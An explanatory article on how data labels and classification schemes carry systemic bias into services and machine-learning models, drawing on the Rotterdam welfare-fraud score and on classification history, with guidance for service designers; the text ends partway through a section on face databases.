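# Data labels and systemic bias: how classifications of people reproduce inequality, and what service designers can do about it

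## What data labels are and how they take on social inequality

A data label is a category, score or tag that an organisation attaches to a person or a record, and that people or software then act on. "Disabled", "low income", a credit score and the word "spam" on an e-mail are all data labels. A label scheme is the full set of available categories and the rules for applying them. For example, a form that offers "married", "single" and "widowed", with instructions for the clerk on how to classify people who have separated, contains a small label scheme. Governments, banks, hospitals and employers use labels to decide who gets a service, how soon, and under how much scrutiny.

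Labels take on social inequality because organisations make them in unequal circumstances. An official may visit one neighbourhood every week and another hardly ever, and a past refusal stays on file as if it were a fact about the person refused. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston (2025) uses "classification" to cover how people sort one another into categories, how some categories come to look natural, and how categories affect people differently. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called the authority to impose such categories symbolic power. A clerk with a card index can classify people this way, but machine learning adds scale because software can carry a pattern in old labels over to every new case.

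### Three kinds of label

Some labels record attributes of people, such as ethnicity, sex or marital status. Their categories change over time and differ between countries, even though the labels look like plain facts. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) discusses a 2017 *New York Times* article that tracked the racial make-up of more than 100 American universities and colleges from 1980 to 2015. The "multiracial" category was introduced only in 2008, and the article's comparisons did not adjust for it. Some students who chose it would earlier have chosen "Black" or "White", so part of any change in the figures for those groups may be due to the new category rather than a change in the student body. Ciston cites work by Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza, who found that European states recorded migrants' education level and marital status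 in varying detail, and that the differences reflected how each state perceived the migrants.

Other labels record an official's judgement. A welfare investigator may mark an application "investigation-worthy", a label that the city of Amsterdam built a model to predict. The label records what the investigator decided with the time, rules and evidence available, and two investigators can read the same file correctly and still disagree. "At risk", "priority" and "creditworthy" are also labels of this kind. Lenders created the idea of creditworthiness to help them lend successfully, and Barocas and colleagues stress that it is not an intrinsic property that people either have or lack.

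Annotations are labels that people apply to examples so that a model can learn from them. Someone might mark thousands of e-mails as spam or not spam, or attach the word "dog" to a photograph. This work, also called annotation, is often outsourced and paid by the hour or by the item. The label schemes are often reused from earlier work. ImageNet, a database of images that developers use to train object-recognition systems, took its hierarchy of concepts from WordNet, a database of words. WordNet's makers had imported word lists from thesauri and other older sources. As a result, Barocas and colleagues note, both databases contain occupations that no longer exist and stereotyped associations with gender.

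A label can become a different kind of label when it is put to a new use, even if nobody alters it. Consider an invented city housing office with 2,000 tenants on two estates, one in the north of the city and one in the south. It has money to give some tenants intensive support, meaning a caseworker who visits weekly and helps with debts, repairs and medical appointments. Housing officers visit tenants and label some "high need", and only those tenants get a caseworker. The office now wants software that suggests whom to label next, and a developer plans to train it on the officers' past labels. That use turns the officers' judgements into annotations, although no officer made them to train software.

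### How a model learns from labels and repeats their errors

The software in the invented office would use supervised learning, in which a developer supplies examples together with the answers. Each example is a row in a table and represents one tenant. The columns, or features, hold what the office has on record, such as rent arrears and repair requests, and one more column holds the answer, called the label. During training, a program adjusts the numbers in a formula until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The finished formula is called the model. The developer then tests the model on rows held back from training and counts how often its output matches their labels. If the score is good, the office applies the model to tenants who have no label yet.

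The target variable is the outcome that the model learns to predict. Often nobody can observe the outcome that matters, so the developer picks a proxy, something on record that stands in for it, such as arrests for crime or health spending for illness. A proxy can badly misrepresent the outcome it replaces. Ground truth means the labels that developers treat as correct in training and testing, whether or not they are. In the housing office, the ground truth is a column of officers' decisions, which are only a proxy for need.

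In an invented example, a north and a south estate each have 1,000 tenants, of whom 100 need intensive support. Officers know the north estate well and label 80 of the 100 as needing it. On the south estate, many tenants speak little English and the officers have no interpreter, so they label only 40. They label nobody by mistake. In the training data, the recorded rate of need is therefore 8 per cent in the north and 4 per cent in the south, and any feature that correlates with the estate, such as postcode or preferred language, helps a model match the labels. A model that reproduced the officers' decisions perfectly would miss 20 tenants in need in the north and 60 in the south, but it would still get a perfect test score because the rows held back for testing contain the same omissions.

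*How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) describes this trap in general terms. When tainted examples serve as ground truth, models that copy them look good under standard evaluation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a different, better-known problem, in which a model can be highly accurate overall and still discriminate systematically against particular groups. For example, a lender's model may reject creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect old refusals to lend in certain neighbourhoods. Breaking accuracy down by group will catch some disparities of that sort, but it would not find the 60 missing tenants on the south estate, because the labels for that estate are themselves wrong.

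In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places developed a program to sort applications, using admission files from earlier years as training data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes the case in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the human selectors had done so before it. A medical journal concluded that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

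Software does not always make inequality worse. Barocas and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate than human decisions and produced smaller racial disparities. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that a model may look poor compared with a world without discrimination but tolerable compared with the officials it would replace.

### Systemic bias, statistical error and prejudice

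Nobody in the invented south estate example need have meant any harm. Systemic bias is disadvantage for some groups that results from how institutions normally work, whether or not anyone intends it. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) define it very similarly in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Special Publication 1270 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They trace it to institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups and devalue others. It can arise without conscious prejudice when the majority simply follows existing rules or norms. Their main examples are institutional racism and sexism, but they also include everyday infrastructure whose designers left out people with disabilities.

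The NIST account separates systemic bias from two other categories. Statistical and computational bias is systematic error in data or calculation. Random errors balance out on average, but systematic errors keep pushing results in the same direction. Barocas and colleagues give the example of delivery estimates that are always a few hours too early. A statistician would call them biased, though they need not wrong any particular group. Human bias covers the mental shortcuts of individuals and groups, many of them unconscious. Schwartz and colleagues warn that being aware of such a bias does not mean people can control it.

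The differences matter because the remedies differ. A housing officer who assumes that migrants exaggerate their troubles is prejudiced, and a manager can supervise or move that officer. If the training table held too few rows from the south estate, more rows would help. Neither measure would provide the missing interpreter. Even if every officer were fair-minded and the table included every tenant, the labels would still leave out 60 people, and more years of the same records would only make the wrong rate look better established. Label bias is error in labels that falls more heavily on one group than on another, and here its cause is systemic.

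Equality law makes a related distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, defines direct discrimination as worse treatment because of a protected characteristic such as race or disability. It defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and gives the example of a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers. A rule that officers assess tenants only in English would be similar.

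An older scheme, proposed by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum in 1996, sorts bias in computer systems by its source. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises the three categories as preexisting bias, rooted in social institutions and practices; technical bias, which arises from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in the context of use. A single label can be subject to all three. The housing office's lack of interpreters is a preexisting bias. If its database allowed only "high need" or a blank, a tenant whom no officer had visited would look the same as one who was doing well, which is a technical bias. An emergent bias would arise if the city's evictions team started to read "high need" as a warning of unpaid rent.

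Schwartz and colleagues also list emergent bias, but they group it with statistical and computational biases, alongside feedback loops. The 1996 grouping is more useful here for planning a service because it gives equal weight to harm that begins only after a label is in use.

### How the choice of target can discriminate

So far, the housing office has known what it wanted to predict but measured it badly. Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in the law review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that an earlier step, choosing what to predict (the target variable) and the classes that divide it up, can itself disadvantage a group, even if staff then apply every label correctly.

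People roughly agree about which messages are spam, but there is no similar agreement about who is a "good" employee. The employer has to decide whether good means selling the most or never being late, and Zuiderveen Borgesius considers an employer that chooses punctuality. Suppose that poorer employees can rarely afford to live in the city centre, so traffic jams and failing trains make them late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further out, this definition puts them at a disadvantage, including those who outperform their colleagues in every other respect. The attendance records may already be accurate, so better record-keeping would not remove the disadvantage.

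An error in the labels also does more damage than an error elsewhere in the table. Barocas and colleagues write that bias in the definition of the target variable is guaranteed to bias the predictions relative to what the organisation wanted to know, while bias in other attributes does not necessarily do so. During training, the program can give little weight to an unreliable feature, but it can't discount a bad label column, because that column defines what a correct answer is.

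In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that reasonable people will disagree about the meaning of "good", and that each definition may weigh more or less heavily on protected groups, often in ways that are not immediately obvious. They said an employer that wants to avoid such effects must therefore consider them from the start. They also credited formal procedures with limiting individual bias, and did not advise employers to go back to instinct. Barocas later added that turning a vague aim into a precise target can bring out the beliefs and values behind a project, so that people can argue about them. That seems right for the housing office too. An officer who labels tenants by feel also uses some definition of "high need", but nobody else can inspect it.

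Most non-discrimination statutes apply only to protected characteristics. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a newly invented class can therefore reinforce social inequality and remain lawful if it correlates with none of those characteristics.

### The label lifecycle

Leslie and colleagues hold that past discrimination can enter an AI project at any point, from the setting of the agenda to deployment. The same goes for a label, whose life begins before any data exist and may continue long after the original project has closed. Its stages, each with the question that matters most there, are these:

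1. Decision to classify: does the service need to sort people at all?
2. Definition: what does each category mean, and who fits none of them?
3. Application: who assigns the label, and under what working conditions?
4. Testing: for which groups is the label most often wrong?
5. Use: what happens to a person who receives the label, or who fails to receive it?
6. Reuse: who else acts on the label, for purposes its makers did not plan?
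7. Correction: how can a person discover a wrong label and get it changed?
8. Retirement: when does the label stop counting, and what becomes of the copies?

Real projects do not follow this order strictly. A bad test result may send a team back to the definition, and when a developer trains a model on old labels, reuse leads back to application. The AI lifecycle in the NIST publication is also iterative, with four stages (pre-design, design and development, deployment, and test and evaluation). Schwartz and colleagues emphasize pre-design, when someone frames the problem and assumes that AI would help with it. They ask which people or teams have the most power over those decisions, because a narrow point of view at that stage can affect everything later.

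### What service designers do

The Government Digital Service's *A day in the life of a service designer at GDS* (2022) defines a service as anything that helps a user do the task they want to do, such as starting a business or proving their identity online. Service designers plan the whole service, including the parts that happen offline. According to the British government's *Service designer job description template*, their work should help the user reach a goal and the government deliver a policy intent. These aims can conflict when a service labels people. For example, a tenant may want somebody to deal with the damp, while the housing office wants to ration its caseworkers.

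The Scottish Government's *Service Designer*, an entry in its service manual, lists the usual products of service design: maps of the user's journey, diagrams of staff workflows, and service blueprints, which show every point of contact between a service and its users. In discovery, the first phase of a project, designers map the existing journey and look for where it fails people. In the next phase, alpha, they draw blueprints and prototype new ways of working.

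Service designers share control over data labels with other staff, and the split varies between organisations. The Home Office's *What do service designers do* (2016) describes designers who work with policy makers, user researchers and data specialists, and who work on many steps outside the digital product. Designers usually have most say over how a label is used and corrected, since they shape the screen on which staff see it, the letter that tells a person about it and the process for challenging it. They influence its definition through the forms they draft. Whether they have any say in the decision to classify depends on how early the team brings them in. Frontline staff or paid annotators apply the label, and data specialists mostly run the tests. Often no one is clearly responsible for reusing or retiring a label, especially when designers build a service for another department and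 then move on, as those at the Government Digital Service mainly do.

In the invented housing office, managers chose the label and the software before the service designer arrived. She drafts the officers' visit form, the caseworkers' screen and the letter to tenants. She has no budget for interpreters, and the data team holds the contract for the model. Before anyone trains the model, she can still ask the managers why the office needs to label tenants to help them.

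## Deciding whether a service should classify people

A service needs a label only if somebody will use it to make a decision. In the invented housing office, managers must decide which tenants get one of a limited number of caseworkers. The office could decide without labelling anyone, for example by assigning caseworkers in the order tenants ask, or by drawing lots among those who ask. These methods have faults too. Tenants who speak little English may never learn that they can ask, and a lottery ignores how badly each person needs help. But once the managers compare the label with these alternatives, they have to state what it would add.

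They also have to state who its mistakes would harm. If the office wrongly labels a tenant "high need", she gets a weekly visit she doesn't need, while a tenant the office overlooks gets no help. In a fraud check, much of the harm falls on innocent people the service flags.

Some Dutch municipalities had apparently given up risk profiling to protect residents' legal position, while others carried on despite the risks, according to a question put to the government in the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament. In a letter that April, FNV en Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights coalition, urged Rotterdam's council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether and how the city could do so lawfully. They wanted the city to help welfare recipients with their paperwork instead.

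### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), by journalists at Lighthouse Reports, describes how the model turned 315 inputs about each recipient into a risk score between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship, whether they played sports, and a caseworker's opinion of their ability to influence others. Each year, officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others received home visits, during which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

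The model learned from past investigations labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, "yes fraud" also covered unintentional breaches of the rules, so honest mistakes and deliberate deception got the same label. Some cases came from random samples, and others came from anonymous tips or themed investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data were labelled "yes fraud", but when the city picked recipients at random, it found a breach in only about 21 per cent of cases.

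The city told the journalists that it wanted early checks so that it could notice changes in people's circumstances before they had received too much or too little money for too long. Recipients do benefit from facing a small repayment now rather than a large one later. Yet the city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If that figure refers to the share of investigations that uncover a breach, the model would have raised it from 21 in 100 to about 32, and the other 68 investigations would have found no breach. Random selection would have found fewer breaches, but it would not have required anyone's relationship history.

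### How to do a category analysis

A category analysis is a close reading of the categories in a data system to find out what they assume about people. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) applies one to the Rotterdam score. The paper doesn't set out a numbered procedure, but a design team could repeat the analysis in five steps.

The first step is to get the complete list of inputs, with a note of what each one records and who enters it. Van Schie and colleagues used a list that Richard Moti, the alderman for work and income, had published in a letter in August 2021. They picked out 14 of the 315 inputs, including the ten below. "Relative importance" measures how heavily the model relied on an input, on a scale where the most important input is 100. It does not show whether the input pushed a score up or down.

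| Input | Relative importance | Did the city remove it in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age at the time of investigation | 100.00 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Days exempt from job applications for medical reasons | 13.82 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age when her first child was born | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
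| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 7.33 | Yes |
| Proficiency in spoken Dutch | 3.84 | Yes |
| Married to partner | 1.10 | No |

The next step is to separate the inputs that record what people did from those that record who they are or what has happened to them. Van Schie and colleagues found that hardly any of the Rotterdam inputs concerned behaviour, apart from missed appointments. Several recorded good reasons for not working, such as illness or caring for a relative, and some of these raised the score.

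The third step is to look for what the list leaves out. It did not include how much welfare a person had received, how long they had received it, or whether they met the legal conditions for it. These are more directly connected to wrongful payments than a person's marriage is.

The team can then put the inputs together and ask what sort of person they describe. When Van Schie and colleagues did this, they saw a woman with a migration background who had become a mother young and had more children than average. This step also helps a team judge proposed repairs. In 2021 the city removed sex, health and language from the inputs in the table but kept children, relationships and the mother's age at her first birth. If only mothers had a value in that last column, it would still have identified them to the model as women.

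The last step is to compare that person with the people the service has distrusted in the past. From the 1970s, Dutch governments cut back welfare and tied it to people's efforts to find work, and those judged not to be trying hard enough often came to be seen as cheats. Later, politicians and commentators debated the "failure of multiculturalism" and contrasted hard-working Dutch citizens with migrants who had supposedly not integrated. Van Schie and colleagues also draw on the historian Chelsea Schields, who traced ideas about family in Dutch welfare policy to publicly funded research from the 1970s. That research associated Black kinship in Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on welfare.

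The history shows a resemblance more than a cause. Van Schie and colleagues blame widely shared beliefs rather than prejudiced individuals, but they do not show that anyone in Rotterdam or at Accenture chose an input because of those beliefs. The city may simply have given the model what its files contained. Those files contained what welfare rules had long required caseworkers to ask about, including partners, children and proficiency in Dutch, so old policy could have affected the score without anyone deciding that it should.

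### What the tests of the model found

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and, through a mistake by the city, its training data without names. The journalists tested the model in two ways. In one, they compared existing groups, such as parents and people without children, and counted how many in each scored in the top tenth. In the other, they made two copies of the data and changed a single characteristic, so that everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. The second test isolates the effect of that characteristic, because everything else about each person stays the same.

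When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. It flagged a quarter more people when everyone was listed as a woman than when everyone was listed as a man. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of 1.7, but listing everyone as having one child produced a factor of only 1.09, so most of the difference came from characteristics that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Younger people scored higher than older ones. When the journalists tested combinations of characteristics, the model flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

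These results show what the model responded to, but not whether it was wrong more often about some groups, because the city withheld the fraud labels. Some of the altered records may also describe unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. The result for age is especially suspect because age was the model's most important input, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

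Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and told the journalists that its own tests had suggested the same. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021.

### Whether anyone could have seen the bias before launch

Van Schie and colleagues argue that a team can easily do a category analysis before a system goes into service, when statistical tests are often difficult. *Gekleurde technologie*, an April 2021 report by Rotterdam's court of audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), partly supports this. The auditors warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased results, two years before the journalists published their tests. However, the city had already been using the model for about four years when the auditors gave this warning.

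Rotterdam had apparently already checked the inputs. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the government relayed the city's statement that developers look critically at whether variables are useful and non-discriminatory. The auditors had found that the city kept poor records of this check. Sex and language still passed it, and without better records it is hard to tell whether the developers missed the problem or decided to accept it.

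Hindsight also makes the bias look more obvious than it was. Van Schie and colleagues already knew the journalists' results when they chose their 14 inputs, but a reader in 2017 would have had several hundred inputs to consider and no hint of which to examine. That reader could have guessed that age mattered, but not whether the model would rate the young or the old as more suspicious.

Careful readers can also disagree about the same list of variables. A five-member advisory commission convened by the foundation Algorithm Audit considered 17 of the Rotterdam variables in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023). It rejected 11, including sex, postcode, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist and a caseworker's view of someone's assertiveness. It accepted missed appointments and reminders to supply information, but also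 age, the most important input, and household type, which van Schie and colleagues think reflects old norms about the family.

The claim therefore seems right for sex, language and children, and weaker for age and household. The city could also have run a statistical test. Lighthouse Reports found that the city's code included a script to check whether people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among high scorers. The city confirmed it had not used the script. A category analysis before launch would at least have given someone a reason to run it.

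The commission added that whether a category is acceptable depends on what the service will do to the people in it. El Aazani and colleagues rejected low literacy as a category because they assumed a strict check, which recipients find stressful and take as a sign of suspicion. They were more open to it if the city wanted to find people who needed help with a difficult form. Moving from checking people to helping them would take more than a friendlier letter. Staff would need training and would have to treat mistakes first as failures of the system.

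Unlike the union and the civil rights coalition, the commission would allow profiling by algorithm under strict conditions. The city would have to be able to explain each selection to the person concerned, which the commission thought impossible with a model made of hundreds of decision trees. The city would also have to keep drawing random samples to check whether the profile repeatedly picked out the same group.

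### Who has the power to drop a label

A designer who finds a bad category may have no authority to remove it. Goodwill, Bendor and van der Bijl-Brouwer (2021), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, offer service designers a framework for "power literacy", by which they mean the ability to recognise who has power in a project, where it comes from and what it does to others. They distinguish five forms:

- Privilege is influence that comes from an unearned social advantage, such as being white or able-bodied.
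- Access power is influence over who takes part in the project and who does not.
- Goal power is the ability to start a project, define its problem and choose its aims.
- Role power is influence over what part each person plays, for example as an adviser or as someone who makes decisions.
- Rule power is the ability to set how people work together, including the language they use and what counts as valid knowledge.

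Goodwill and colleagues based their framework on social theory and interviews with seven service designers in the Netherlands and Canada, who had 10 to 30 years' experience. Four said that power usually came up only after somebody had noticed a harmful effect, when the main decisions had already been made. The researchers then adapted four of the framework's forms of power from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who analysed power in networks, and took privilege from feminist theory.

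A team uses the framework by answering a set of questions about each form of power, such as who initiated the project and what they had already decided. An accompanying field guide recommends "power checks", which are pauses at critical moments to discuss how power is affecting the design. Goal power matters most at the start. Access power needs attention again when the team interprets its research, because designers often do that without the participants. In the invented housing office, a check would show that the managers have the goal power and that no tenant has access to the discussion. The designer would then know to ask the managers about dropping the label and to invite tenants to the discussion.

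The evidence behind the framework is thin. All seven interviewees were white, and the researchers deliberately chose people who already thought about their own power. They did not interview any of the people that design projects affect. Goodwill and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave the question of how designers can act on a power imbalance once they notice it to later research.

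Some critics within service design doubt that this kind of awareness can do much. Van Amstel, Serpa and Secomandi (2025) argue in *Systemic Oppression in Service Design* that the few works in the field that deal with oppression confuse it with power between individuals in an organisation, when it is a relationship between social groups. They call the investors, directors and politicians who set the conditions for designers' work "metadesigners", and argue that a designer who joins their discussions gains no real power over strategy. They want designers to side with the people a service oppresses and to learn from social movements. Akama, Light and Agid, in *Amplifying the politics in Service Design*, likewise find power literacy in the field inadequate, and point out that designers can refuse to carry on.

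Goodwill and colleagues' power literacy framework takes social structures into account, since privilege is one of its five forms of power, and Van Amstel and colleagues do not direct their criticism at it. But the framework's immediate effect is to inform designers, who may still be overruled. In Rotterdam, much of the known pressure came from auditors, a trade union, a civil rights coalition and journalists, none of whom worked on the project. A designer with little goal power may achieve more by making sure that such people can see the list of inputs.

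### The dispute over demographic data

The journalists who tested the Rotterdam model wanted to know how it treated ethnic minorities, but the best substitute for ethnicity they could find was language. They asked the city how many welfare recipients had a migration background, and the city refused to tell them. Their evidence on ethnicity is therefore indirect, and most attempts to measure discrimination have the same problem.

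*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) sets out the arguments for and against collecting demographic data. Nearly every test for unfair treatment compares groups, so the tester has to know who belongs to which group. Leaving ethnicity or sex out of a model offers little protection, because other inputs correlate with them. Missing data can also hide a need for help. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and localities failed to record patients' race, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities were.

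The first reason not to classify people is that every way of getting the data has drawbacks. Asking people is usually the most accurate method, but many will not answer. Staff or annotators can judge from a photograph or a text, or software can guess from a surname and postcode, but both methods sort people without their knowledge and often get them wrong. The categories may also fit nobody well, which is a problem with the wording of the label scheme. Once the data exist, someone may use them for another purpose. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status after they learned that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

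Distrust also damages the data. For *Valuing lived experience and co-design solutions to counter racial inequality*, Quyoum and Wong (2024) interviewed 100 people from minority ethnic groups in England and Scotland about digital services. One woman in Manchester complained that services never made clear why they asked about ethnicity. She disclosed as little as possible and was likely to answer "Black other". An analyst who took that answer at face value would miss that it reflected her caution as well as her ethnicity.

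People who want to measure discrimination can accept quite strict limits. Andrus and Villeneuve discuss having an independent third party hold the data, so that the organisation being tested never learns any individual's answers. They would also require a clear and limited purpose, strong security, and later contact with participants to explain how the organisation used their data and ask whether it may continue. Technical methods can hide individuals within the data, but they make the results somewhat less accurate.

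Anonymity solves only part of the problem for those who worry more about surveillance, because data about some members of a group can help an authority track the rest. They would want the people concerned to help decide which categories to use, what counts as unfair and who may see the data. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest data trusts, in which an independent trustee looks after pooled data, and data cooperatives, in which people pool and govern it themselves. They also accept that interviews and small studies can sometimes reveal unequal treatment without a large database. They argue that if the main harm is that the system exists, collecting demographic data will probably make matters worse, because people will start discussing how to repair the system rather than whether it should exist.

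A service should therefore decide whether to classify people before it asks anyone for their ethnicity. If it does classify them, it can limit the data it collects. For example, Rotterdam already investigated some recipients at random. An independent body could have asked those people to volunteer their background and compared the model's errors across groups, without adding ethnicity to everyone's file.

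### Questions that should stop or change a project

Rules alone do not guarantee that anyone will ask such questions in time. Auditors at Rekenkamer Utrecht concluded in *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) that city staff did not always follow the rules on algorithms, so it was sometimes unclear whether they had done enough to reduce the risks. Rotterdam has made some progress, since its auditors' second report was considerably milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. A named person should record the answers to the questions below before the organisation signs a software contract.

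The first four can stop a project:

1. What decision will the label change? If nobody can name one, the service does not need the label.
2. Could the service offer help to everyone, respond to requests or draw at random? If one of these would do, try it first.
3. Does the label work better than those alternatives, by enough to justify what happens to people it picks out wrongly? If nobody has made the comparison, do not launch.
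4. Can staff tell a person in plain words why the service selected them? If they can't, use a simpler method or none.

The others should change it:

5. Which inputs record who people are, or what a caseworker thought of them? Remove any that have no clear connection with the purpose, then check whether another input gives away the same information.
6. Would the same inputs be acceptable if the service used them to investigate people instead of helping them? If not, rule out that use in writing.
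7. Whom has this service distrusted or neglected in the past? Test how the label treats those groups, and postpone the launch until the results are in.
8. Who can cancel the project, and have they heard from the people it would label? If not, arrange that meeting before anyone designs a screen.

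## Defining the categories

Once a service decides to classify people, somebody has to write the list of categories. *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's study of classifications ranging from causes of death to race, describes an ideal list as one that sorts by a single consistent principle, has no overlapping categories, and gives every case a place. Bowker and Star had never found a working scheme that met all three conditions, and they doubted that one could exist.

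The marital status question on an ordinary form mixes different kinds of category, and its options overlap and leave some people out. "Married" is a legal status, "single" often describes how someone lives, and "widowed" refers to a past event. A widow who has remarried fits two boxes, and a man who has separated from his wife may feel that he fits none. Whoever writes the options determines who will have trouble answering, usually without meeting those people.

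### The choices behind a list of answers

A short list is quick to choose from and produces groups large enough to compare, but it puts unlike people together. From 1977 to 1997, the US government's standard categories included "Asian or Pacific Islander" as a single race, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). This hid figures for Native Hawaiians among those for much larger Asian populations until the government split the category. A long list can produce groups so small that their members are identifiable. If the invented housing office offered its 2,000 tenants a choice of 40 languages, some languages would have only one or two speakers, and anyone who saw the totals for an estate could guess who they were.

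If a form lets people tick only one box, those who belong in two have to leave one out. Allowing several answers fixes this, but the analyst then has to decide how to count people who tick more than one box. With seven boxes, there are 127 possible combinations. Suppose that of 100 tenants, 60 tick only A, 30 tick only B and 10 tick both. The office can report 70 people in group A and 40 in group B, which adds up to 110. It can also create a third group, "two or more", which reduces A to 60 and B to 30. On a form with more boxes, this third group would include people who may have no answers in common. If group B's grant depends on its size, the choice of method affects how much money the group gets.

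An "other" option lets everybody answer, but an analyst learns from it only that none of the listed categories fit. Bowker and Star call this a residual category and found that people who design classifications rely on it heavily. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, give an example from a well-known dispute over software that predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Journalists tested the software for racial bias using the sheriff's record of each defendant's race, which was "Other" in 343 cases. Researchers then argued at length about the software, but few asked how the sheriff's office had decided anyone's race.

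A free-text field postpones the need for a residual category such as "other". Before anyone can count the answers, a clerk or a program has to sort them into categories that the respondent never sees. A service that uses free text should therefore keep the original words beside the code. It should also use separate codes for a refusal, a "don't know" and a question that nobody asked, since a blank could mean any of them.

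The last choice is who gives the answer. Self-description respects what people know about themselves, but it may not match how others treat them. Benthall and Haynes argue that race is largely a category that other people assign, with consequences for those labelled Black whatever they think of themselves. A landlord who turns someone away acts on what he sees, so an observer's guess can sometimes be better evidence of discrimination. But such a guess is poor grounds for deciding what a person may do. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes Giggle, an app for women that used face recognition to check that each new user was a woman. Anyone the software did not classify as a woman could be shut out, however she described herself.

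### When officials assign the category

Apartheid South Africa is an extreme case of officials assigning categories to people. The Population Registration Act of 1950 required the state to assign every resident a race, and other laws used that label to determine where people could live, whom they could marry and which schools their children could attend. Bowker and Star show that the definitions were loose. The Act defined a white person partly by appearance and partly by whether others generally accepted that person as white, and the two tests could conflict. To decide, officials relied on everyday impressions and crude checks, such as whether a pencil would stay in someone's hair. People could appeal to a board, and members of the same family sometimes received different racial classifications.

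One of them was Sandra Laing, a schoolgirl whose parents were both officially white. In 1966 officials reclassified her as Coloured, the official term for people of mixed descent, and police took her out of her white boarding school. The state later reclassified her as white. Bowker and Star use the term torque for the twisting of a life when an official category pulls one way and the person's family, history and surroundings pull another. Most people hardly notice a classification scheme, because their category fits. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) applies the concepts of torque and residual categories to commercial software that labels faces by gender.

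The Act's vagueness let officials decide each case as they liked, while the identity card presented the result as a fact. A precise rule of descent would also have separated families, so stricter definitions would not have solved the problem. The label was so destructive because so many other decisions depended on it. In 1977, the US government used a similar test, partly to collect data for enforcing civil rights law. The Congressional Research Service reports that the federal rule for people of mixed race was to record the category that best reflected how their community recognised them. Twenty years later, the government made self-identification the preferred method, except where observation was more practical.

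### How people change in response to a label

Categories can also change the people in them, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect. In essays that began with *Making Up People* (1986), Hacking described how people who learn of a classification may live up to it, resist it or organise around it. Experts then revise the description because it no longer fits, and people respond to the new version. Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality, a diagnosis that was rare until the 1970s, when it spread rapidly in North America. Patients learned from therapists, television and one another what the condition was like, and their symptoms changed along with the experts' account of it.

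The evidence for looping consists mostly of case histories, which make it hard to separate the effect of a label from other influences. The effect works differently when people don't know about their label. A welfare recipient can't adjust her behavior to match a risk score she hasn't been told about, though the repeated home visits it prompts may still change how she behaves. In the housing office, tenants would soon learn that "high need" brings a caseworker. Some would describe their troubles more fully at the next visit, while others might hide them for fear that the office would doubt they could manage a tenancy. After a year or two, the same words on the form would describe somewhat different people, and a model trained on the early records would not account for the change.

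### Race and gender in databases of faces

Developers of face-analysis software need labelled photographs, and they have had to decide which labels to use for race and gender. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined these decisions in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*. They collected 277 research papers on face analysis from 2014 to 2019, listed the image databases the papers mentioned, and read the documentation for 92 of the databases. In 33 of these, the makers had labelled each image with the person's gender, and in 15 of those 33 they had also labelled race. Another 25 databases had only a summary, such as the percentage of women, and 34 had no information on race or gender.

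For 29 of the 33 databases with gender labels and nine of the 15 with race labels, Scheuerman and colleagues found no explanation of where the categories came from or how they were applied. Almost all the gender schemes had two categories. One database of public figures had labels for "male" and "attractive woman" but none for other women or for attractive men.

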